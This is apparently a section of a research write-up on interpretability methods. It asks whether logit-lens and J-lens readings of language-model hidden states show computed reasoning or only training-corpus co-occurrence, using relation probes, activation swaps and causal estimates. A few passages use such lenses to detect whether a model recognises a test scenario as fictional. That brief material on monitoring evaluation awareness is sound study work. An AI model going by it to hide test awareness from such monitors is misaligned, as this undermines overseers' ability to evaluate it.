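| Features | Object count, tested on GPT-J | Object count, tested on OLMo | Co-occurrence count, tested on GPT-J | Co-occurrence count, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with LRE scores | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| log-probability and accuracy only | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
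| always guess the average | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

LRE scores helped most in predicting object frequency on GPT-J, where the result was more than double the baseline. On OLMo, the gain was 0.08, which is smaller than the variation in the results (0.12 to 0.17). For co-occurrence counts, LRE scores did no better on OLMo than guessing the average every time. On GPT-J they reached 0.76 against the baseline's 0.57, but these results also varied, by 0.12 and 0.15. Merullo and colleagues describe the co-occurrence predictions as barely better than the baseline. Guessing the average is hard to beat because most co-occurrence counts cluster around it.

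For a lens study, this method could at best separate common objects from rare ones in a model with closed data. It could not replace a corpus index, because a matched control token must have roughly the same count as the word under test. Even if each estimate is within a factor of ten of the true count, two tokens with the same estimate could have true counts that differ by a factor of a hundred.

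### A follow-up on Olmo 3

Rohweder and colleagues repeated part of the frequency analysis in October 2026 on Olmo 3 7B and found a weaker relationship. They used 28 relations whose subjects are named entities and counted documents in the three mixes that make up the model's training text. This took about 1,200 CPU core-hours and 3.6 TB of disk, a small fraction of the space that a full infini-gram index would need. Their correlations appear here beside those of Merullo and colleagues:

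| Count | Causality, earlier OLMo models (Merullo and colleagues) | Faithfulness, Olmo 3 7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| subject and object together | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| subject | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| object | 0.59 | 0.57 |

With 28 relations, the usual 95% interval around 0.46 runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the result supports some relationship but leaves its size uncertain. For the same reason, the correlation for object frequency is not clearly stronger than the one for co-occurrence. The two columns also differ in the model, in whether they use rank correlation, in whether they count documents or training sequences, and, most importantly, in how they score LREs.

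That last difference probably matters a lot, because faithfulness is easy to achieve when a relation has few possible answers. The landmark relation that Merullo and colleagues excluded is in the newer set and has a faithfulness of 92%. For the universities that people attended, Olmo 3 outputs "University" for 54 of 91 people, and an LRE that returns the same word counts as faithful each time. Both scores use only the first token of the object. By contrast, relations between people and their parents have hundreds of possible answers and a faithfulness of about 7%.

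First-token scoring also produced an error. The LREs for the birth and election years of presidents initially had a faithfulness of 1.00, because the tokenizer puts the space before a year in its own token, so the model and the LRE both only had to predict a space. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Anyone who compares a lens reading with corpus counts for numbers risks the same error.

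Rohweder and colleagues mainly propose a lens for one type of entity. They put a name into the prompt "{} is known for", multiply its hidden state by Jacobians averaged over other entities of the same type, and record how highly the result ranks the model's answer to a factual question that was not in the prompt. A version that subtracts the states of the reference entities still had a correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness, well above that of any corpus count. They conclude that an LRE works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state before the model is asked for it.

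The result is less clear on other models. Across seven models, the correlation for this version ranged from 0.43 to 0.74, and the plain logit lens did better on GPT-J and Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 8B, adding a single line break before the prompt raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues also mention 2026 work by Valer and colleagues, who found that the linearity of a relation varies with the model, the layer and the wording of the prompt.

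Corpus frequency could affect the LRE through prominence, so both explanations may be right. A fact that appears in thousands of documents about a person is likely to be one of the first things a model would write about that person. No one has separated frequency from prominence by changing the training text.

There is better evidence that frequency helps a model learn facts in the first place. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked recall across six OLMo checkpoints and many languages. From early in training, the model was more likely to answer correctly on facts that were more frequent in the pretraining corpus, and this relationship grew stronger over time. However, the study measured correct answers, and the constellations show that a model can answer correctly without a good LRE.

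### Theories of linear structure

The older theories concern word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In a good set of embeddings, the step from "man" to "woman" is nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2019), Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst traced such steps to a modified form of PMI:

$$\text{csPMI}(x,y) = \text{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y)$$

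Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the two words occur together. For embeddings that reproduce the corpus statistics exactly, all the pairs in an analogy can share the same step only if they have the same csPMI.

In this theory, linearity depends on how uniform the statistics are across pairs. A relation could be uniform even at a low count, so the theory doesn't directly predict a threshold like 2,000. Sampling noise might connect uniformity to frequency. If mentions are independent, a count of 21 has a typical random error of about 22%, and a count of 2,000 has one of about 2%, so a regular pattern would be much harder to learn from 21 mentions. Merullo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

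Jiang and colleagues argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) that next-token training itself favours linear representations. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* gives frequency a more explicit role. It derives which features the training loss will preserve in a form that a linear probe can read when a model has too few dimensions to keep them all. In the simplest case, a feature's priority is its frequency multiplied by its usefulness for prediction. A frequent fact could therefore still be left out if it seldom helps to predict the next word.

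Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive an entire shape from co-occurrence counts. They start from a known result about embeddings of the word2vec type, which learn the strongest patterns in a matrix that is close to the PMI matrix:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

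where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities.

Now take the twelve months. January and February occur together about as much above chance as June and July do, because the excess depends mostly on how far apart two months are. The part of $M$ that covers the months then has a special form in which each row is the previous row moved along by one place. The basic patterns of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. In English text the slowest wave, which goes round once a year, is the strongest. The two main coordinates of month number $t$ are therefore proportional to

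$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right)$$

and the months lie on a circle in calendar order. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia have this circle, and so do the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. For years, which do not wrap around, the same approach predicts an open curve, and a linear probe can read the date from it. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries, including those of musical chords, where it recovers the circle of fifths.

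### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle in their Wikipedia embeddings would disappear if months never appeared together. They left the text alone and edited the co-occurrence counts, setting the count for each pair of months to the value it would have if the two were independent, which made the PMI between any two months zero. They describe this change as equivalent to removing every sentence in which two months occur together.

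The circle survived. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in the right order, and the similarities between them closely matched the original counts that the researchers had erased. (They left "May" out of the analysis because of its other meanings.)

Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. January and February are still similar because they occur near the same words. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the calendar order, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. Karkada and colleagues also show mathematically why the edit has so little effect. It changes 144 entries in a matrix of 625 million, whereas the seasonal pattern grows stronger with every seasonal word in the vocabulary.

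They cite a similar finding from 2020 by Chiang and colleagues, who removed every sentence containing both words of an analogy pair, such as "king" and "queen". The embeddings could still complete the analogies. Neither experiment involved retraining a large language model, so the effect of the same removal on an LLM's hidden states is still unknown.

A corpus baseline that uses only direct co-occurrence counts can miss an association that the corpus does contain. Suppose a lens shows "February" at the word "January", but no window in the corpus contains both words. PMI would give "February" no support, although a list of words with neighbours similar to those of "January" would put it near the top. This is another reason to include word-vector similarity in the regression.

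The months also differ from most of the facts in LRE studies because thousands of words depend on the season. Probably few words depend on which constellation a star belongs to, so removing the sentences that mention both the star and the constellation might remove nearly everything the corpus contains about that fact.

### Missing words in a lens reading

Researchers sometimes treat a word's absence from a lens list as evidence that the model hasn't retrieved it. The experiment with 22 countries shows how weak this evidence can be. Rohweder and colleagues chose only countries for which Olmo 3 7B correctly named both the capital and the largest city. Its LRE, a readout designed for capitals, found 12 of the 22:

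| Countries | Model's answer correct | LRE's top token correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9 from the original dataset | 9 | 7 |
| 13 added countries, rarer in text | 13 | 5 |

For eight of the 13 rarer countries, the right capital was missing from the top of the reading, although the model itself gave the right answer every time. The LRE instead repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, and gave "Paris" for Ivory Coast and Morocco. The sample is small. If the 12 successes were spread at random among the 22 countries, at least seven would be among the nine more common ones about 8% of the time. But the difference is in the same direction as the one Merullo and colleagues found for whole relations.

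A general-purpose lens is likely to miss more, because it has no constant to select the relation. Rohweder and colleagues compared what their entity lens shows with what the model writes about an entity unprompted. They had the model continue two neutral openings, such as "{} is best known for", and checked whether the continuation mentioned the object. For cities, the country appeared in the continuation 96% of the time and among the lens's top five tokens 71% of the time. For people, the father's name appeared in the continuation 11% of the time and in the top five 1% of the time. The absence of a father's name from the lens's top tokens is therefore very weak evidence that the model has not stored it.

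Name confusion can also keep a word off the list. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the entity lens gave "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", since "CNC" is a common abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which Rohweder and colleagues attribute to a rabbi named Henry Sobel. A corpus search can expose this quickly. If most passages with "Sobel" are about someone other than the actor, the lens may be showing that person's associations.

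A word can also be missing because of a correction meant to remove bias. Subtracting a lens's average reading over other prompts removes tokens that the lens ranks highly everywhere, but it can also remove the answer. Rohweder and colleagues tested their lens on 61 French speakers, using the model's answer about each person's native language as the target. When they subtracted the states of eight people who were not French, "French" had a median rank of 47. When they subtracted the states of eight French people instead, its median rank was 665. With the same eight French people but no subtraction, it was 55. The reference prompts should therefore not share the property under investigation.

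When a word is missing from the lens reading, the most direct check is to ask the model the question. If it answers correctly, it has the knowledge and the lens has failed to show it at that layer and position. The researcher can then estimate how often the lens fails this way by testing it on other facts from the same relation that have similar co-occurrence counts and that the model also answers correctly. The object's absence in the case under study is informative if the lens shows the object for 18 of 20 such facts, but barely informative if it does so for only 8 of 20, as the result for the rarer countries would suggest.

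This check is harder to apply to a word like "fictional" in a test of evaluation awareness, because there is no list of cases in which the model certainly knew that the scenario was fictional. Nobody has measured how frequency affects such readings. Still, the results for facts are a reason not to treat the absence of "fictional" from a J-lens list as a sign that the model took the scenario to be real.

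## Deciding what a match or a mismatch with the corpus shows

The main objection to corpus baselines is that a language model learns nearly everything it knows about spiders from its training text, so corpus counts should predict many of the words it uses to answer a question about them. If a lens shows "spider" for the prompt about the animal that spins webs, and "spider" also tops the list of words found near "webs", the model may still be using "spider" to work out the number of legs.

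That is true, but a corpus baseline doesn't test what the model computes. It tests how much the reading adds to what a researcher could have guessed. Let $R$ be the appearance of the token in the reading, $M$ the hypothesis that the model uses the word as a step towards its answer, and $A$ the hypothesis that the word is there only by association. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M \mid R)}{P(A \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid M)}{P(R \mid A)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(A)}$$

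The reading affects the odds only through the first factor on the right. Suppose "spider" would appear 95% of the time if the model used it and 90% of the time by association alone. The factor is then 1.06, and the odds barely change. If association alone would produce the word only 2% of the time, the factor is about 48. A corpus baseline helps to estimate $P(R \mid A)$. When the reading matches the baseline, the hypothesis that the model used the word is about as likely as it was before the researcher looked at the lens, so support for it must come from other evidence.

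A base model is a product of its training text, so some sufficiently complicated statistic of that text would predict every logit-lens reading. The claim that a reading goes beyond the corpus is therefore meaningful only if it names the statistic, as in "beyond what pair counts in 100-token windows predict".

### Common cause or mechanism

When counts predict a word, the corpus may be a common cause of the lens reading and the model's output. The training text may have linked two words so strongly that the second turns up in both the hidden states and the output, whatever the prompt asks. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, give an example from models like BERT, an older type that fills in missing words. The model completes both "Paris is the capital of" and "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".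 "Paris" shares a sentence with "France" 31,535 times in the training text, about ten times as often as with "Germany". The study didn't use a lens, but a reading of "France" would have looked like retrieval of a relevant fact in either sentence. In the second sentence, where "France" is wrong, the association would explain both the reading and the answer.

Alternatively, the model may have learned from the corpus a mechanism that really uses the word. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" is an example, because the number of legs in the answer changed with the animal.

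The prompt can be a common cause too. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and set it four kinds of task. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists in all of them. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states at the question:

| Task | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|
| name the language | answer changed from Spanish to French |
| answer a question that depends on the language | author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, currency from peseta to franc |
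| continue the passage | none: the model still wrote fluent Spanish |
| say whether the language changes partway through | none: the model still noticed an inserted French sentence |

The results were similar across eight passages. When the model was writing Spanish, the word "Spanish" in the list was not connected to that task, though a reader would naturally assume it was. Neither the lens nor a corpus count could have revealed this, because the word was about equally visible in every task.

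### Two ways for the check to fail

A corpus check gives a false negative when it leads a researcher to dismiss a word that the model does compute with. This will happen often if the researcher treats a match with the corpus as proof that the model doesn't use the word. In factual questions, the model could hardly have learned the intermediate step without text that mentions it near the clue, so the counts will tend to predict the same words that are used in correct reasoning.

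A false positive is a word that seems to go beyond association but doesn't. Apart from the counting errors described earlier, paraphrase is probably the most common cause. A medical question from Jia and colleagues describes a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. In RedPajama, the disease's name occurs about 50,000 times near "muscle weakness" but never near "diminished motor strength", although the two phrases mean almost the same thing. If a lens showed the disease after the second phrase, the counts would make the reading look like a medical inference.

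Adding synonyms to the query only sometimes helps. For one question, "throbbing headache" never occurred near the correct diagnosis, "hypertensive emergency". When Jia and colleagues added "pounding headache" and two similar phrases, the correct answer rose from fourth place to first. For another question, adding "high blood pressure" and two other synonyms of "hypertension" left the correct answer's count at zero and raised its competitors' counts. In a third, the patient smelled burnt rubber, which has no standard medical synonym. The list of synonyms should also be settled before looking at the lens readings, and any matched control tokens need the same treatment.

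Two words can also be associated through other words that occur with both. Word embeddings recovered the order of the months even after researchers had erased every direct association between month names, so a pair count of zero doesn't rule out a statistical explanation.

A word can also appear in later readings because it was copied from the prompt, even if the corpus doesn't link it to the words around it. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can prime it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The simplest control is a prompt that mentions the word in passing. Another is to mention both possible answers, as the same study did in a test where the model had to repeat or switch its last choice between A and B. The prompt named both strategies, but the J-lens strongly showed only the one that fitted the reported outcome, which copying alone would not explain.

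The counting window can be too narrow or too wide. In the middle layers, the J-lens's top word stays the same across neighbouring positions more often than chance would predict. A reading late in a long prompt may therefore come from a topic mentioned near the beginning, which counts around the latest words would miss. A window wide enough to cover a whole topic makes this error less likely, but it also makes more of the words the model uses look like mere associations.

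### When counts and a model score the same

The co-occurrence ranker of Jia and colleagues is a good test of whether we can conclude that a language model does little more than count when a table of counts performs just as well. With either corpus, the ranker's accuracy on the medical exam questions was within three percentage points of the language model's, and neither difference is statistically significant.

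The ranker and the models were often right on different questions:

| Share of questions | Dolma counts and OLMo 7B | RedPajama counts and LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| both right | 24.8% | 24.2% |
| both right, expected if independent | 20.6% | 20.9% |
| only the counts right | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| only the model right | 19.3% | 22.8% |
| same answer, right or wrong | 38.3% | 34.5% |

If OLMo's answers had followed the counts, OLMo and the counts would both have been right on about 44% of the questions, which is OLMo's overall accuracy. The actual share is only slightly above what two unrelated methods would produce, and even that small excess could be due to some questions being easier than others. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 for the first pair and 0.19 for the second.

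If OLMo relied on the Dolma counts, it should have done best on the 197 questions where they favoured one diagnosis most strongly. The ranker was right on 59.4% of those questions, but OLMo was right on only 40.6%, compared with 45.4% of the remaining questions.

This rules out OLMo doing what this particular ranker does, but OLMo could still rely on association. The ranker uses only five short phrases per question and no synonyms, so a model with better statistics would often disagree with it, even if that model used nothing but statistics. The ranker did only modestly better on the exam stage that tests basic science (51.2%) than on the stages that test clinical reasoning (44.3%).

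A logit lens and a word-counting baseline may both detect test awareness with an AUC of 0.7 but detect it in different transcripts. The researcher should report how often both are right on the same transcript, as well as the two scores.

### Changing the word inside the model

Interventions provide a more direct test of whether a model uses a word. To swap two words, Gurnee and colleagues take their J-lens directions at a given layer, $v_s$ for the source word and $v_t$ for the target, and put them side by side in a matrix $V$. They then compute

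$$c = V^{+}h \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so the two numbers in $c$ give the amount of each direction in the hidden state $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If a state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new state contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and everything outside these two directions stays the same.

The 70% success rate on two-hop prompts, which Opus 4.5 matched, comes from 50 prompts with a random replacement from the same category. The "spider" direction might contain some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves at various depths. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the first swap had worked by changing the answer directly, both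 should have taken effect at the same depth.

They also built a direction for each intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the concept through different clues. They split each direction into a part made of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, although that part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on 6% when they held the concept's J-lens components at their original values. So the effect depended mainly on the J-lens directions rather than the size of the disturbance.

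In a broader test, researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

A successful swap shows that the model uses the word, but the model may still be using it by association. "Ant" and "legs" together might favour "6" much as symptoms favour a diagnosis. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swap, such as France for China, to prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed correctly in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. This shows that many later computations can use the same direction. But a naive Bayes table could also pick "Beijing" from "China" and "capital",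 so the result doesn't show how the model combines them.

Steering along a direction can also change a model's output even if the model does not otherwise use that direction. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether J-lens directions carry information about who did something and who had it done to them. Interventions on these directions did not change how the models assigned the roles, but steering along them changed two of the three models' output about the roles. The J-lens list was roughly the same for variations of a sentence. Co-occurrence counts also cannot distinguish the roles, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. Agreement between the lens and the counts is therefore no evidence about who did what to whom.

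The most informative swaps are those that should change the output to something other than the swapped-in word. Replacing "spider" with "ant" meets this condition because the expected answer is "6". Removing "fictional" and then counting how often the model writes that a scenario is fictional is less informative because the intervention may only make the model less likely to write that word.

Failed swaps also need careful interpretation. In the tests with 16 kinds of question, failures were most common when the J-lens direction for the original word was already weak, as it was for number words. The model may have handled small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have had the wrong direction for them. A failed swap is more convincing if the same swap works on another task with the same text, as it did in the Spanish experiment. Swapping a few matched controls would show whether a successful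 swap depends on the particular word.

### Prompts where association gives the wrong answer

A researcher can also choose prompts for which association and correct reasoning predict different words. Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 such "anti-patterns", which keep the expected type of answer but change the relation, so that "X worked for Y" becomes "X acquired Y". The model gave the associated word for one of these, the prompt about what Paris is not the capital of, but not for all of them. The browser Safari appears in the same sentence as "Apple" 269 times, and the model correctly completed "Safari is a product of" with "Apple". It completed "Safari was sold to" with "Boeing", which makes no sense as an answer but shows that the verb affected the prediction.

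Prompts with one right answer are better for a lens study, because a reading can then favour either that answer or the associated word. Arithmetic is a good source of such prompts. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens rank of 21 peaked first in Opus 4.5, followed by 42 and then the answer, 49. Separate interventions confirmed that these numbers mattered at those depths. 20 and 22 are natural controls because they should appear near the numbers in the prompt about as often as 21 does. The corpus might contain "4 + 17 = 21", but a researcher can search for that string or choose larger numbers whose sum never appears.

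### Estimating the effect of the counts themselves

Swaps and difficult prompts show how a trained model behaves, but not whether a statistic of the training text caused the behaviour. Testing this directly would require changing the text and retraining the model. Merullo and colleagues made no causal claim about frequency because retraining is expensive. Elazar and colleagues tried to estimate the effect without retraining.

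They start from a diagram of what they assume influences what, from the facts in the world to the training text and the model's prediction. The diagram identifies the confounders $Z$, which affect both the supposed cause $X$ and the outcome $Y$. The effect of setting $X$ to a given value is then

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

In the case most relevant to lenses, $X$ is whether an object is the one that occurs most often with the subject, and $Y$ is whether the model's prediction matches it. $Z$ is the size of the co-occurrence count, sorted into five bands. Each subject's most frequent companion is compared with its second most frequent in the same prompt. The table gives the estimated effect in percentage points, alongside two other possible influences:

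| Model | Object most frequent with the subject | Object most frequent with the wording | Exact sentence in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| average of 25 retrained BERT models | 17.8 | 9.1 | 3.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's data | 5.8 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

A hypothetical model that always answered correctly would have an effect of only 0.2 in the first column, so the tendency of true facts to be frequent doesn't explain the results. Models with random weights stayed within half a point of zero.

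The effect varied greatly between relations. Across the 25 BERT models, it averaged 57.6 points for capitals, 1.9 for places of birth and almost nothing for occupations. If newer models behave similarly, association is a much more plausible explanation for a reading of "France" after "Paris" than for a reading of someone's birthplace. However, a small effect may also mean the model never learned the facts.

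These estimates assume that the diagram includes everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption. It may fail for the relation with the largest effect, between products and their manufacturers. Many product names contain the maker's name, which would raise the count and make the answer easy to guess. Elazar and colleagues didn't test how sensitive the results are to such omissions. All 32 models are also fill-in-the-blank models, and nobody has made the same estimate for a lens reading.

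### What each combination of results supports

The table below applies when the researcher has a baseline suited to the lens and has shown that the swap can change the model's behaviour on another task.

| Do counts predict the token? | Does swapping it change the behaviour as expected? | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The model uses the word. The swap is the evidence for this, and the reading adds little. The model may still be using a learned association. |
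| yes | no | The word is associated with the prompt. The reading gives no reason to think that it drives this behaviour. |
| no | yes | The model uses the word, and the chosen counts don't explain its presence. This is the best case for an inferred step, once paraphrase, third words, copying and the window are ruled out. |
| no | no | The reading is unexplained. It may be lens noise, an association that the counts missed, or information that the model uses for something else. |
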